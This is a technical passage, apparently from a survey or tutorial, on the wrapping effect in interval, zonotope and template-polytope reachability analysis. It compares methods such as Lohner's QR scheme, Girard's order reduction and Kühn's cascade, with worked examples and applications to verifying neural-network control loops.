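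For this shear, the overestimate stays limited. After ten steps, the accumulated errors have a computed horizontal radius of $165\epsilon$, while the true radius is $55\epsilon$, and the ratio of computed to true radius tends to 3. The ratio grows exponentially when the eigenvalues differ in magnitude. With $M = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$, the second row of $B_k$ shrinks like $2^{-k}$, so the inverse grows like $2^k$. After ten steps, the computed radius is about $8{,}170\epsilon$ and the true radius is about $26\epsilon$. Plain boxes would give the exact widths here because $M$ has no negative entries.

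Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov conclude in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (2005) that the method works well only if all eigenvalues have the same magnitude, and that it normally breaks down, either because the wrapping becomes excessive or because the computer can no longer invert $B_k$ with guaranteed bounds. The running example is one of the good cases because both its eigenvalues have magnitude 0.5.

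### Lohner's QR method

Lohner's remedy keeps the axes at right angles. His method computes the same matrix $MB_k$ but uses only the orthogonal factor $Q$ of its QR factorisation, $MB_k = QR$. The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular and have length 1, and $R$ is zero below the diagonal. The first column of $Q$ points along the first edge, the second along the part of the second edge perpendicular to the first, and so on.

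```
for k = 0, 1, ...:
    P := M B_k
    sort the columns of P by edge length, longest first
        (edge length = column length times width of the box in that coordinate)
    factor P = Q R
    B_(k+1) := Q
    c_(k+1) := M c_k + centre of the error box
    r_(k+1) := |Q^T M B_k| r_k + |Q^T| w
```

The inverse of an orthogonal matrix is its transpose $Q^T$, whose rows also have length 1. The absolute values in each row add up to at most $\sqrt n$, so an error box of radius $\epsilon$ in every original coordinate has a radius of at most $\sqrt n\,\epsilon$ in the rotated coordinates (about $1.41\,\epsilon$ in the plane), however long the computation has run. The drawback is that the old set, a slanted parallelepiped after the multiplication, must be enclosed in a rectangular one.

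Sorting the edges by length, so that the first axis follows the longest one, reduces the area that the enclosing rectangle adds. For example, ten shears turn the square of radius $(1,1)$ into a parallelogram of area 4 with half-edges $(1,0)$ and $(10,1)$. The enclosing rectangle has area 44 if the first axis follows the short edge, but 4.4 if it follows the long edge.

Lohner built the method into AWA, an ODE solver that expands the solution as a Taylor series in time and bounds the error of each step. Its successors VNODE and VNODE-LP kept the QR step and added a more accurate formula for advancing the solution, according to *Exponential Enclosure Techniques for the Computation of Guaranteed State Enclosures in ValEncIA-IVP* (Rauh, Westphal and colleagues, 2013). In 2016 Nedialkov and colleagues still considered the method the most successful general scheme.

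Nedialkov and colleagues examine blunting, a compromise between the parallelepiped and QR methods by Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino. Blunting scales the parallelepiped method's columns to length 1 and adds to each a multiple of the matching column of $Q$, which pushes nearly parallel columns apart. A small multiple gives almost the parallelepiped method and a large one almost the QR method. On a two-dimensional system with decay rates 1 and 2, the parallelepiped method gave reasonable sets for a few steps but much too large ones by the ninth, while blunting gave slightly tighter sets than QR. On other systems, the ranking depended on the eigenvalues and the multiple, and they found no method clearly best. They also had no good rule for choosing the multiple.

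### Wrapping as an unstable iteration

So far we have treated wrapping as the geometric problem of finding a shape that fits. In *A New Perspective on the Wrapping Effect in Interval Methods*, Nedialkov and Jackson proposed treating it as a problem of numerical stability. An ordinary numerical method is unstable if it amplifies old errors when the true solution does not. The radius of an enclosure also follows an iteration, with the matrix $|B_{k+1}^{-1}MB_k|$, and wrapping occurs when this iteration grows faster than the powers of $M$. Reducing wrapping then means finding a more stable iteration, and we can use eigenvalues to check whether we have found one.

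For the QR method without sorting, $MQ_k = Q_{k+1}R_{k+1}$, so the iteration matrix is $|R_{k+1}|$. This matrix is triangular, so its spectral radius depends only on its diagonal and equals that of $R_{k+1}$. Repeating this factorization is simultaneous iteration, a textbook algorithm for computing the eigenvalues of $M$. If the eigenvalues have distinct magnitudes, the diagonal of $R_k$ converges to those magnitudes. The spectral radius of $|R_k|$ therefore tends to the true rate, $\rho(M)$, whereas the rate for plain boxes remains $\rho(|M|)$.

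Nedialkov and Jackson (2001), in *Some Recent Advances in Validated Methods for IVP's for ODE's*, report that when the eigenvalues have distinct magnitudes, the guaranteed error bound is not much larger than the corresponding bound for an ordinary Taylor method with the same step size and order. If a complex pair dominates, $R_k$ never settles and the spectral radius of $|R_k|$ oscillates at or above $\rho(M)$, but their examples suggest that the overall error normally stays close to the ordinary method's. In the running example, the larger diagonal entry of $R_k$ varies between 0.5 and 1.0 from step to step, but the product of the entries at each diagonal position over $k$ steps is roughly $0.5^k$. The radius shrinks at the true rate apart from a factor that grows at most linearly with $k$.

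The stability view also exposes a kind of growth that no choice of axes can cure. For the scalar equation $\dot y = \lambda y$ with $\lambda < 0$, where wrapping is impossible, Nedialkov and Jackson show that an interval Taylor method of order $k$ with step $h$ diverges if

$$\left|\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{(\lambda h)^i}{i!}\right| + \frac{|\lambda h|^k}{k!} > 1.$$

The second term comes from the bound on the truncation error. With $k = 4$ and $\lambda h = -2.25$, the first term is 0.62, so the ordinary method's solution decays, but the sum is 1.69, so the intervals grow. An engineer who sees this growth in a fast-decaying plant should reduce the step size or change the integration formula.

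### Kühn's counterexample

The eigenvalue results assume the same matrix $M$ at every step. Kühn found a simple sequence, in which the map changes between steps, on which the QR method fails exponentially. The sequence is a shear along the $x$-axis, its inverse, a stretch of the $x$-axis by 2, a shear along the $y$-axis, its inverse, and the inverse of the stretch. After these six maps, every point is back where it started.

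The second column of the table shows one cycle of the QR method, starting from the square of radius $(1,1)$. The third column shows the same cycle without sorting the matrix columns.

| After | Longest edge first | Original order |
|---|---|---|
| shear along $x$ | 2.12 by 0.71, tilted | (2, 1) |
| its inverse | (1, 2) | (3, 1) |
| stretch | (2, 2) | (6, 1) |
| shear along $y$ | 4.24 by 1.41, tilted | 9.19 by 0.71, tilted |
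| its inverse | (4, 2) | (7, 1) |
| inverse stretch | (2, 2) | (3.5, 1) |

With sorting, the square's radius doubles every six steps, and Kühn gives the growth after 1,000 steps as a factor of $10^{50}$. Plain boxes grow even faster, by a factor of about 9.9 per cycle in the long run.

Without sorting, the radius grows only linearly, to $(6,1)$ after two cycles and $(26,1)$ after ten, while the sorted version reaches $(1024,1024)$, so the exponential growth comes from the sorting. In the original order, the product of the matrices $R_k$ is the true map written in the turning axes, so its diagonal entries stay bounded if the true map does. Taking absolute values doesn't change the magnitudes of the diagonal entries. It affects only the entries above the diagonal, which can then grow polynomially. Re-sorting the columns breaks this triangular structure, and Nedialkov and colleagues say they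 do not know how to include such permutations in their analysis.

Sorting is still worth using. In ten dimensions, a polynomial bound can involve the ninth power of the number of steps, and in the example of the ten shears, sorting cut the area by a factor of ten in a single step. The parallelepiped method usually breaks down, but it works on Kühn's cycle because its matrix returns to the identity every six steps. Kühn responded by using sets with more edge directions than dimensions.

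### Fixed axes for the running example

If the loop multiplies the state by the same matrix throughout, one good set of axes may be enough. For a constant matrix $B$ the growth rate is $\rho(|B^{-1}MB|)$. In the running example $M$ has the eigenvalues $0.375 \pm 0.331i$, and taking the real and imaginary parts of an eigenvector as columns gives

$$B = \begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.661\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B^{-1}MB = \begin{pmatrix}0.375&0.331\\-0.331&0.375\end{pmatrix}.$$

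In these coordinates, $M$ is a scaled rotation and the box rate falls from 1.0 to $0.375 + 0.331 \approx 0.71$. The table gives the hull of each stored set in the original coordinates, starting from the square of radius $(1,1)$.

| Step | True set | Plain boxes | Fixed axes | QR method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.25, 0.50) | (1.25, 0.50) | (1.81, 1.25) | (1.25, 0.96) |
| 3 | (0.20, 0.34) | (1.20, 0.59) | (0.90, 0.64) | (0.20, 0.40) |
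| 5 | (0.065, 0.033) | (1.20, 0.60) | (0.45, 0.32) | (0.16, 0.092) |
| 10 | (0.0027, 0.0015) | (1.20, 0.60) | (0.079, 0.056) | (0.0092, 0.0076) |

Fixed axes start out worse than plain boxes because the initial square is not aligned with them, so its slanted enclosure has a hull of radius $(2.5, 1)$. Later, they give tighter enclosures than plain boxes. Under the disturbance of radius $(0.01,0.01)$ that made plain boxes grow without limit, the hull radius settles at about $(0.087, 0.053)$.

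A scaled rotation still causes wrapping in these axes. If the running example kept the same angle but contracted by a factor of 0.9 per step instead of 0.5, its boxes would grow by 27 per cent per step.

Ellipsoids avoid this because a linear map turns an ellipsoid into another ellipsoid. In the fixed coordinates above, a disc shrinks by half at every step. Every stable $M$ maps some ellipsoid strictly inside itself, but not every stable $M$ has such a box. Arnold Neumaier's 1993 paper, *The Wrapping Effect, Ellipsoid Arithmetic, Stability and Confidence Regions*, belongs to this line of work, which goes back to the 1960s. However, the sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, so it needs a new enclosure at every step. Ellipsoids also enclose boxes loosely, since the smallest disc around a square has 1.57 times the square's area.

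For oscillating linear systems, Rauh and colleagues use complex-valued coordinates. In real coordinates, each oscillating pair of states forms a rotating $2\times2$ block, whereas in complex coordinates each state independently follows $z(t) = e^{\lambda t}z(0)$. A rectangle in the complex plane still wraps when it turns, so the solver, ValEncIA-IVP, encloses the exponent $\lambda$ and computes the state at time $t$ directly from the initial set, without putting a box around each intermediate set. This gives shrinking enclosures for stable linear systems whose complex eigenvalues are not repeated. The solver is intended for predictive control, which requires answers within milliseconds.

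### Revol's comparison

Revol tested several of these ideas on iterations $x_{n+1} = Ax_n + b$ with interval vectors. She compared plain boxes, Lohner's method without sorting, and three sets of fixed orthogonal axes. One set came from a single QR factorisation of $A$ and two from its singular value decomposition (SVD), which gives the directions that $A$ stretches most. She also tried the method that computes only every $k$-th iterate, and affine arithmetic, which tracks shared error terms symbolically.

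Revol used random $10\times10$ and $100\times100$ test matrices, adjusted so that the iteration is stable but plain boxes diverge. Half were built from well-conditioned matrices and half from nearly singular ones. In half of the cases, Revol also rescaled the coordinates by factors of up to $10^{10}$.

In ten dimensions, plain boxes and all four coordinate methods were diverging rapidly after 30 to 40 iterations. Only affine arithmetic and the $k$-step method converged. In 100 dimensions, affine arithmetic only delayed the divergence, and it took over 70 seconds, while Lohner's method took less than 0.1 seconds. The SVD axes helped with badly scaled matrices, especially in the first iterations. Otherwise, plain boxes were best for well-conditioned, well-scaled matrices, and Lohner's method was best for ill-conditioned ones. Revol recommends rescaling the matrix first, then running plain boxes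 and Lohner's method in parallel.

The divergence of Lohner's method is hard to reconcile with theory. Revol cites a bound by Nedialkov and Jackson under which the method's interval widths shrink with the powers of $\rho(A)$, up to a constant factor and the effect of $b$. She attributes the weak results of the coordinate changes to the extra interval operations they require, since a program cannot replace the computed product $QQ^T$ with the identity.

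The formula printed in the paper suggests another explanation. It takes each new $Q$ from the factorisation of $R_nQ_n$, as eigenvalue programs do, but this $Q$ gives only the latest rotation of the axes, not their accumulated orientation. When the eigenvalues have distinct magnitudes, these rotations shrink towards zero, and the method would revert to plain boxes. If Revol's code follows the printed formula, we can learn little from her results about the method that Lohner proposed.

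### When a neural network closes the loop

With a neural controller, $M$ depends on the state. A ReLU network is affine on each of its regions, with slope $K_i$ in region $i$, so a linear plant has the closed-loop matrix $A + BK_i$ there ($B$ is again the plant's input matrix). The matrix changes as the reachable set moves from region to region, as in Kühn's example. With smooth activation functions, the matrix changes continuously.

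Axes fitted to one region may then be wrong for the next. Suppose the controller of the running example saturates in a neighbouring region, where its output is constant and the loop matrix is the plain shear $A$. If the loop alternates between the two regions, the true set shrinks by half every two steps. Boxes in the fixed axes that worked well before grow by 22 per cent every two steps, and plain boxes grow by 43 per cent. The QR method can follow the alternation because it recomputes its axes at every step. Each factorisation takes on the order of $n^3$ operations for $n$ states.

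The harder case is a set that lies across the boundary. For nonlinear systems, Lohner's method encloses all the derivatives of the map over the current set in an interval matrix, takes the new axes from its midpoint and carries the rest as uncertainty. In the example, each entry of the matrix can now lie anywhere between its values in the two regions:

$$\begin{pmatrix}[0.75,1]&[0.5,1]\\ [-0.5,0]&[0,1]\end{pmatrix}.$$

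With this matrix, boxes grow at a rate of 1.71 per step in the original axes. In the fitted axes the rate rises to 2.06, because the change of coordinates mixes entries that interval arithmetic treats as unrelated, although a single slope determines all four. Turning the axes does not remove this dependency loss, which can quickly dominate. In Revol's preliminary experiments with interval matrices whose entries were uncertain by about a thousandth, the widths were millions of times larger within five iterations than with the midpoint matrix.

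A verifier can avoid the interval matrix by using one fixed slope for the whole set and putting the mismatch in the error box $w$. The wrapping then depends on the size of $w$. The ODE methods rely on errors that are tiny compared with the set, but a network's relaxation error grows with the set and can be a sizeable fraction of it. Near-parallel axes are then especially dangerous, because the inverse matrix magnifies an error that is already large.

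All of this requires the verifier to have a usable slope for the network. If it encloses the control input in a separate box, the axes can follow only the plant's matrix $A$, so they turn with the uncontrolled plant. Neural-loop tools that need both moving axes and curved sets can instead use preconditioned Taylor models, which apply the QR idea to polynomials.

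## Zonotopes and the cost of keeping them small

The sets with more edge directions than dimensions that Kühn used are zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre $c$ and any number of generators $g_1, \dots, g_p$, and it contains all points of the form

$$c + \beta_1 g_1 + \dots + \beta_p g_p, \qquad -1 \le \beta_i \le 1.$$

A box in $n$ dimensions is a zonotope with $n$ generators, one along each axis. The hexagon formed earlier from a square and a diagonal segment has the three generators $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$.

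A matrix $M$ maps the point above to $Mc + \beta_1 Mg_1 + \dots + \beta_p Mg_p$, so the image is exactly the zonotope with centre $Mc$ and generators $Mg_i$. To compute the Minkowski sum of two zonotopes, the verifier adds their centres and combines their lists of generators. The interval hull of a zonotope has radius $\sum_i |g_i|$.

Wrapping disappears because the absolute values are taken only after the matrices are multiplied. After $k$ steps, an initial generator $g_i$ becomes $M^k g_i$, so an initial box of radius $r_0$ has a hull of radius $|M^k|\,r_0$ rather than $|M|^k r_0$.

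The representation is also compact. A zonotope with 20 generators in six dimensions can have 31,008 faces, but 126 numbers describe it. The face count comes from a formula in Althoff and Frehse's *Combining Zonotopes and Support Functions for Efficient Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems*.

Zonotopes alone do not prevent dependency loss. With a separate zonotope for the control, the computed set in the running example still grows by a factor of 2.57 per step. The cancellation between plant and controller is preserved only if the state and the control share the factors $\beta_i$, which requires the verifier to pass the zonotope itself through the network.

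### A control error at every step

In the running example, the loop multiplies the state by $M = \begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.5\\-0.5&0\end{pmatrix}$. Suppose the verifier bounds the network's output only to within $\pm e$, so the control is $u = -0.5x_1 - x_2 + \delta$ with $|\delta| \le e$. Each step then adds a line segment with generator $Be = (0.5, 1)e$. Later steps multiply this generator by $M$, giving $(0.875, -0.25)e$, then $(0.531, -0.438)e$, then $(0.180, -0.266)e$, and so on towards zero.

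Starting from a known state, the zonotope's hull after $k$ steps has the radius

$$e\,\big(|B| + |MB| + \dots + |M^{k-1}B|\big).$$

The sum converges, and the set stays within about $2.2e$ in position and $2.1e$ in velocity however long the loop runs. Enclosing the set in a new box at every step instead gives $r_{k+1} = |M| r_k + |B|e$. Because $|M|$ has the eigenvalue 1 with eigenvector $(2,1)$, part of every new error never decays, and in the long run the box's radius grows by $0.8e$ in position and $0.4e$ in velocity per step. After 100 steps it is about $(80, 40)e$.

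With a neural network, $e$ usually grows with the set. Suppose $e$ is at most $\eta$ times the position radius. The largest position radius $R$ of the zonotope then satisfies $R \le R_0 + 2.19\,\eta R$, where $R_0$ is the initial set's contribution. If $\eta$ is below about 0.45, the enclosure stays bounded and shrinks to a point. The re-boxed set, however, grows exponentially for every positive $\eta$, by 8 per cent per step at $\eta = 0.1$. Without the wrapping, the analysis can therefore tolerate a fairly inaccurate description of the network.

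### Girard's rule, and how wrapping returns

The price is the growing list of generators. A disturbance box or a solver's error box adds $n$ of them at every step, so 1,000 steps with six states leave about 6,000 generators to multiply each time. Tools therefore cap the number, usually by capping the order, which is the number of generators divided by the dimension:

```
for k = 0, 1, ...:
    c := M c + centre of the error set
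    G := [M G, generators of the error set]
    if G has too many columns:
        G := generators of a larger zonotope with fewer columns
```

*Reachability of Uncertain Linear Systems Using Zonotopes* (Girard, 2005) gave a rule for order reduction that later papers still use as a baseline. To reduce a zonotope to order $\rho$, the rule keeps $(\rho-1)n$ generators and replaces the others with the box that encloses their sum. The box has $n$ generators, so the total is $\rho n$. The rule boxes the generators with the lowest score $\|g\|_1 - \|g\|_\infty$, which is the sum of the entries' magnitudes without the largest one. In the plane, this is the smaller of the two magnitudes, so a generator scores zero if it lies along an axis.

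Take five generators in the plane and a limit of order 2, or four generators:

| Generator | Length | Score | Girard's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(4, 3)$ | 5.00 | 3.0 | keep |
| $(-2, 3)$ | 3.61 | 2.0 | keep |
| $(5, 0.1)$ | 5.00 | 0.1 | box |
| $(0.5, -0.4)$ | 0.64 | 0.4 | box |
| $(0.3, 0.3)$ | 0.42 | 0.3 | box |

The last three fit into a box of radius $(5.8, 0.8)$, so the new generators are $(4,3)$, $(-2,3)$, $(5.8,0)$ and $(0,0.8)$. The area grows by 9 per cent, from 229 to 249. The rule boxes $(5, 0.1)$, although it is one of the two longest generators, because it is nearly parallel to an axis. Combastel's earlier rule boxes the shortest generators instead. Here it would keep $(5,0.1)$ and box $(-2,3)$, and the area would grow by 17 per cent.

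Girard's reduction leaves the hull's radius at $(11.8, 6.8)$. This holds in general because, as Althoff and Frehse note, the reduced zonotope is tight in the axis directions. An engineer who plots only the hulls will therefore not see the loss at the step where it happens. It appears at the next step if, for example, the map rotates the plane by 45 degrees. The original five generators then give a hull of radius $(8.3, 9.8)$, while the reduced four give $(8.9, 10.3)$. The rotation turns the empty corners of the small box outwards, as in the plain box method, and repeated reduction puts a new box around the old one's surplus.

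### Choosing what to box

Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, turn this delayed loss into a number. They define the wrapping cost of boxing a generator $g$ just before a map $M$ as

$$W(M, g) = \big\|\,|M||g|\,\big\|_1 - \|Mg\|_1.$$

The first term is the summed radius of the hull if the verifier boxes $g$ and then applies $M$, and the second is the summed radius if it applies $M$ to $g$ directly. This is the comparison between $|M|$ and $M$ from the test for plain boxes, applied to one generator and one step. For the three generators boxed above and the 45-degree rotation, the differences between the two terms are 0.14, 0.57 and 0.42, which add up to the widening of the hull. Boxing $(-2,3)$ would have widened it by 2.83.

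For a 45-degree rotation in the plane, $W$ is $\sqrt2$ times Girard's score, so the two rankings agree, but they can disagree for other maps. In the running example, the newest error $(0.5,1)e$ has a score of $0.5e$ but a $W$ of zero, because $M$ maps the segment and its box to sets with the same hull, $(0.875, 0.25)e$. One step later, the generator is $(0.875,-0.25)e$, and its score and $W$ are both $0.25e$, so Girard's rule ranks the two generators in the wrong order for this loop.

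This matters when the verifier can keep only a few generators. The table shows hull radii in units of $e$ for the running example with the control error, starting from a known state. In the two middle columns, the limit is four generators, and the verifier keeps two and boxes the rest.

| Step | All generators | Four, Girard's score | Four, wrapping cost | Re-boxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (1.91, 1.69) | (1.91, 1.69) | (1.91, 1.69) | (2.16, 1.69) |
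| 5 | (2.09, 2.04) | (2.09, 2.04) | (2.09, 2.04) | (3.76, 2.48) |
| 10 | (2.18, 2.09) | (3.57, 2.71) | (2.36, 2.16) | (7.76, 4.48) |
| 20 | (2.19, 2.09) | (3.10, 2.46) | (2.36, 2.18) | (15.8, 8.48) |

Even Girard's rule with four generators avoids the steady drift of the boxes over these 20 steps. Choosing generators according to the wrapping that results brings the set to within 8 per cent of the true hull and keeps it there.

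RAZeR also uses a second kind of reduction, which Joseph Scott and co-workers proposed. Their method picks $n$ of the generators as a basis, writes each surplus generator as a combination of them, and lengthens the basis generators to cover it. To absorb $(0.3,0.3)$ into $(4,3)$ and $(-2,3)$, it lengthens the first by 8.3 per cent and the second by 1.7 per cent. This is the parallelepiped method again, and it has the same weakness when basis generators are nearly parallel. If the second were $(4.1,3)$, both would have to become about twice as long to absorb the same small generator.

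For each surplus generator, RAZeR uses the map of the coming step to compute a penalty for boxing and one for absorbing, then takes the option with the lower penalty. Krsmanović and colleagues argue that order reduction should prepare the set for the next map rather than tidy up after the last one. They tested the method on eleven nonlinear scenarios at orders 3, 5, 10 and 20, for a total of 44 runs. RAZeR completed all 44, Girard's rule 43, Combastel's 39, a variant that boxes along the principal axes of the surplus generators 18, and Scott's method 9. In the failed runs, the sets exploded in size.

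The ranking was reversed, however, on the "JET" benchmark at order 3, where Scott's method gave an enclosure almost six times as tight as RAZeR's, and Girard's and Combastel's rules both failed. RAZeR also did worse than Combastel's rule by a factor of 7.5 on one "ROBE" run. Krsmanović and colleagues attribute such cases to poor predictions of the next map. Overall, RAZeR matched or beat the best of the four fixed methods in 82 per cent of cases, while using about 10 per cent more computing time. None of these tests used a neural controller, whose slope may be harder to predict.

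An engineer who suspects that order reduction is loosening the enclosure should first allow more generators. In the same results, raising the order from 3 to 20 on the benchmark "LALO-W05" made the enclosure from Girard's rule 28 times tighter and increased the computing time from 38 to 43 seconds. Switching from Girard's rule to RAZeR at order 3 tightened the enclosure by only 20 per cent.

Looking more than one step ahead is possible but slow. Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of method as a control problem in *Predictive Zonotope Reduction*. At each step, their program tries sequences of reductions over the next few steps, compares the resulting hulls with those of an unreduced zonotope, and applies the first reduction of the best sequence. The result stays sound when the method changes, because every method encloses the set it receives. They built the program to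 monitor a simulated robot arm while it runs, not for reachability analysis. In the RAZeR experiments, an adapted version with a horizon of one step took five times as long as RAZeR on average, and one with a horizon of five steps took 100 times as long, often without a tighter result. An optimiser can also search for the smaller zonotope, using linear constraints from Sadraddini and Tedrake's *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (2019) that guarantee containment.

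### Kühn's cascade

None of these rules is guaranteed to prevent exponential growth over long runs. Kühn gave such a guarantee in 1998 by controlling how often the verifier boxes large generators. He stores the zonotope as $m$ blocks of $n$ generators each, ordered from small to large.

With two blocks, the obvious rule is to box whichever is smaller, together with the new error. Kühn points out that this fails. The rule treats the blocks alike, so each of them gets boxed every second step on average, and the growth is exponential again. His own rule is asymmetric:

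```
map both blocks with M
if (new error + small block) is no larger than the large block:
    small block := box around (new error + small block)
else:
    large block := box around everything
    small block := 0
```

For example, suppose the map is the identity and every error has size 1. The sizes of the small and large blocks are then $(0,1)$, $(1,1)$, $(0,3)$, $(1,3)$, $(2,3)$, $(3,3)$, $(0,7)$ and so on. The large block is boxed at steps 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31, and the gap between these steps doubles each time.

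For real maps, the small block can grow exponentially between these complete reductions because the rule repeatedly re-boxes it. But it starts from zero after each one and must grow to the size of a larger large block before the next. Suppose each complete reduction multiplies the size of the large block by at most $\gamma$. After $r$ reductions the large block may have size $\gamma^r$, and a small block that grows exponentially needs a number of steps proportional to $r$ to reach that size. The first $r$ reductions therefore take on the order of $1 + 2 + \dots + r$ steps, or about $r^2/2$. After $k$ steps there have been at most on the order of $\sqrt{k}$ complete reductions, so the overestimate is at most of order $e^{c\sqrt{k}}$.

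With more blocks, the rule finds the largest block whose size is exceeded by the combined size of the smaller blocks and the new error. It encloses that block and everything below it in a box and leaves the rest exact. Repeating the argument for $m$ blocks gives a bound of order $\exp(c\,k^{1/m})$. Time and storage grow only linearly with $m$, and Kühn found values of $m$ between 3 and 15 typical.

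The theorem allows a different map at each step, as long as one constant bounds every product of consecutive maps and another bounds every error. The six-map cycle on which Lohner's sorted QR method doubles the set meets both conditions. With ten blocks and an error of $10^{-10}$ at every step, Kühn's enclosure over 1,000 steps was indistinguishable on his plot from the best possible one. For the Hénon map, a map of the plane whose derivative changes from point to point, the enclosure with 15 blocks lasted for more than 33,000 iterations. For the Lorenz equations, adding blocks eventually made no difference, because the orbit he followed is unstable and the remaining growth was true expansion.

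A neural feedback loop can easily violate the second condition, because relaxation errors grow with the enclosure. The theorem compares the reduced zonotope with an unreduced one that has the same error terms, and takes the size of those terms as given. Kühn also left open whether the bound holds when the program must account for rounding errors.

### Never feeding a reduced set back

Le Guernic, Girard and Maler (2006), in *Efficient Computation of Reachable Sets of Linear Time-Invariant Systems with Inputs*, found a way to avoid wrapping using only boxes, provided the linear map is fixed. They attribute wrapping to mixing Minkowski sums with linear maps, and their algorithm keeps the two operations separate. When they are mixed, the sums make the set more complicated, which forces the verifier to simplify it, and the linear map then propagates the simplification error.

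If every step applies $M$ and adds the same error set $\mathcal{W}$, the set after $k$ steps is

$$M^k\mathcal{X}_0 \,\oplus\, \mathcal{W} \oplus M\mathcal{W} \oplus \dots \oplus M^{k-1}\mathcal{W}.$$

The algorithm computes it with three sets:

```
X := initial set;  V := W;  S := {0}
for k = 1, 2, ...:
    S := S + box(V)          # S is never multiplied by M
    X := M X
    V := M V
    output box(X) + S
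```

The program maps the sets `X` and `V` but never adds anything to them, so they stay as simple as they were at the start and need no reduction. It collects the boxes in `S`, which it never maps. Since the sum of two interval hulls is the interval hull of the sum, the output is the exact interval hull of the reachable set of this linear system. For the running example, this gives the "All generators" column in the table. The program needs only an exact copy of the initial set, one segment for the error and one box.

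In experiments by Le Guernic and colleagues with 200 state variables and 100 steps, the boxed version used 3.7 megabytes of memory, compared with 133 megabytes for the version that keeps every generator. Both took a little over two minutes.

Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues (2022), in *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets*, use the same separation to control the total error. They too compute the effect of the uncertain inputs separately and never multiply the accumulated set by the dynamics, though they collect it as a zonotope and reduce it with Girard's rule. For each reduction they prove that the distance between the old and the new set is at most the radius of a ball around the box that replaces the chosen generators. Because no later map can magnify this distance, the distances add up:

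$$\varepsilon_{k+1} = \varepsilon_k + (\text{bound for the reduction at step } k).$$

The user sets one overall tolerance. The algorithm reserves a share of it for order reduction, releases that share evenly over time, and at each step raises the order until the new error fits within the amount released. The error bound is conservative because it measures the size of the boxed generators rather than the space that boxing adds. For the generator $(5,0)$ it gives 5, although boxing this generator changes nothing. Unlike the one-step costs in RAZeR, however, the bound is a guarantee.

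### Why a changing map breaks the shortcut

Under a neural controller, the loop matrix changes from step to step. With the matrices $M_1, M_2, \dots$ and error sets $\mathcal{W}_1, \mathcal{W}_2, \dots$, the set after $k$ steps is

$$M_k\cdots M_1\mathcal{X}_0 \,\oplus\, M_k\cdots M_2\mathcal{W}_1 \oplus \dots \oplus M_k\mathcal{W}_{k-1} \oplus \mathcal{W}_k.$$

When all the matrices are equal, an error's contribution depends only on its age. An error that is three steps old contributes $M^3\mathcal{W}$ at both step 10 and step 50, so the old sum stays valid and each new step adds a single term. When the matrices differ, each new matrix multiplies every existing term from the left, so the old sum can't be updated by just adding a term.

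Reusing the old sum `S` would be unsound. In the running example, the errors after three steps are $(0.5,1)e$, $(0.875,-0.25)e$ and $(0.531,-0.438)e$, so `S` has radius $(1.91, 1.69)e$. Suppose that the controller saturates at the third step, which makes the loop matrix for that step the plain shear $A$, and that the control error is still $e$. The newest error is again $(0.5,1)e$, but the two older ones are now $(1.5, 1)e$ and $(0.625,-0.25)e$. The true radius is therefore $(2.63, 2.25)e$, which `S` does not cover.

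The algorithm also relies on the error set being the same at every step. A verifier can assume a common bound $e$ in advance and check at each step that the network's relaxation error on the current set stays below it. No similar method works for the changing matrices. Each past error needs its own product of matrices, and the verifier has to update all of these products at every step. This is the same work as propagating a zonotope without reduction, and according to Kühn the total work is proportional to the square of the number of steps. In Taylor-model tools, past errors stored this way are called symbolic remainders.

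Support functions, which describe a set by how far it extends in chosen directions, have the same difficulty. Althoff and Frehse point out that methods for nonlinear plants use a constantly changing linear approximation, and that existing support-function algorithms do not scale when the dynamics change.

The quadratic growth in computation hardly matters for short runs. A plant with six states and one error box per control step needs about 1,200 products of small matrices over 50 steps. If an ODE solver takes 100 steps within each control step and adds an error box at each one, the totals rise to 5,000 boxes and about 12.5 million products. The verifier can reduce this computation by boxing old errors that have already decayed, or by using Kühn's cascade, whose guarantee holds even when the maps change.

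## Choosing polytope directions that fit the closed loop

A zonotope describes a set by its edges, whereas a template polytope describes it by its faces. The verifier fixes a list of directions $d_1, \dots, d_m$ in advance and then stores one number per direction, the offset $b_i$:

$$\hat{\mathcal{X}}_k = \{\, x : d_i \cdot x \le b_i \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, m \,\}.$$

In the plane, a box is the template polytope with the directions $(\pm1,0)$ and $(0,\pm1)$. Adding the four diagonals $(\pm1,\pm1)$ gives an octagon. A template polytope's description stays the same size at every step, so the verifier never has to reduce it. Whether the set wraps depends on how well the directions fit the closed loop.

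### Support functions and the update rule

The support function of a set $\mathcal{X}$ measures how far the set extends in a direction $d$:

$$h_{\mathcal{X}}(d) = \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} d \cdot x.$$

The smallest offsets that still enclose $\mathcal{X}$ are $b_i = h_{\mathcal{X}}(d_i)$. For a box with centre $c$ and radius $r$, the support function is $h(d) = d\cdot c + |d|\cdot r$.

Since $d \cdot (Mx) = (M^{\mathsf T} d)\cdot x$, a linear map changes the support function in a simple way:

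$$h_{M\mathcal{X}}(d) = h_{\mathcal{X}}(M^{\mathsf T} d).$$

To find how far the new set extends in direction $d$, the verifier evaluates the old set's support function at $M^{\mathsf T}d$. The support function of a Minkowski sum is the sum of the support functions, so a disturbance from a set $\mathcal{W}$ adds $h_{\mathcal{W}}(d)$.

If the verifier keeps the initial set, it can apply the rule $k$ times and evaluate $\mathcal{X}_0$ in direction $(M^{\mathsf T})^k d$, which is exact. Wrapping begins when it keeps only the latest offsets, because $M^{\mathsf T}d_i$ is usually not a template direction. The verifier must then write it as a combination $y_1 d_1 + \dots + y_m d_m$ with nonnegative weights, which gives the bound

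$$d_i \cdot Mx = \sum_j y_j\, (d_j \cdot x) \le \sum_j y_j b_j.$$

A linear program finds the weights with the smallest bound. The surplus arises because the sum combines offsets that the true set may reach at different points. If $M^{\mathsf T}d_i$ is a positive multiple of a single template direction, there is nothing to combine and the bound is exact. So a template generally wraps unless $M^{\mathsf T}$ sends each of its directions to a multiple of another. (Boxes under a nonnegative matrix remain an exception.)

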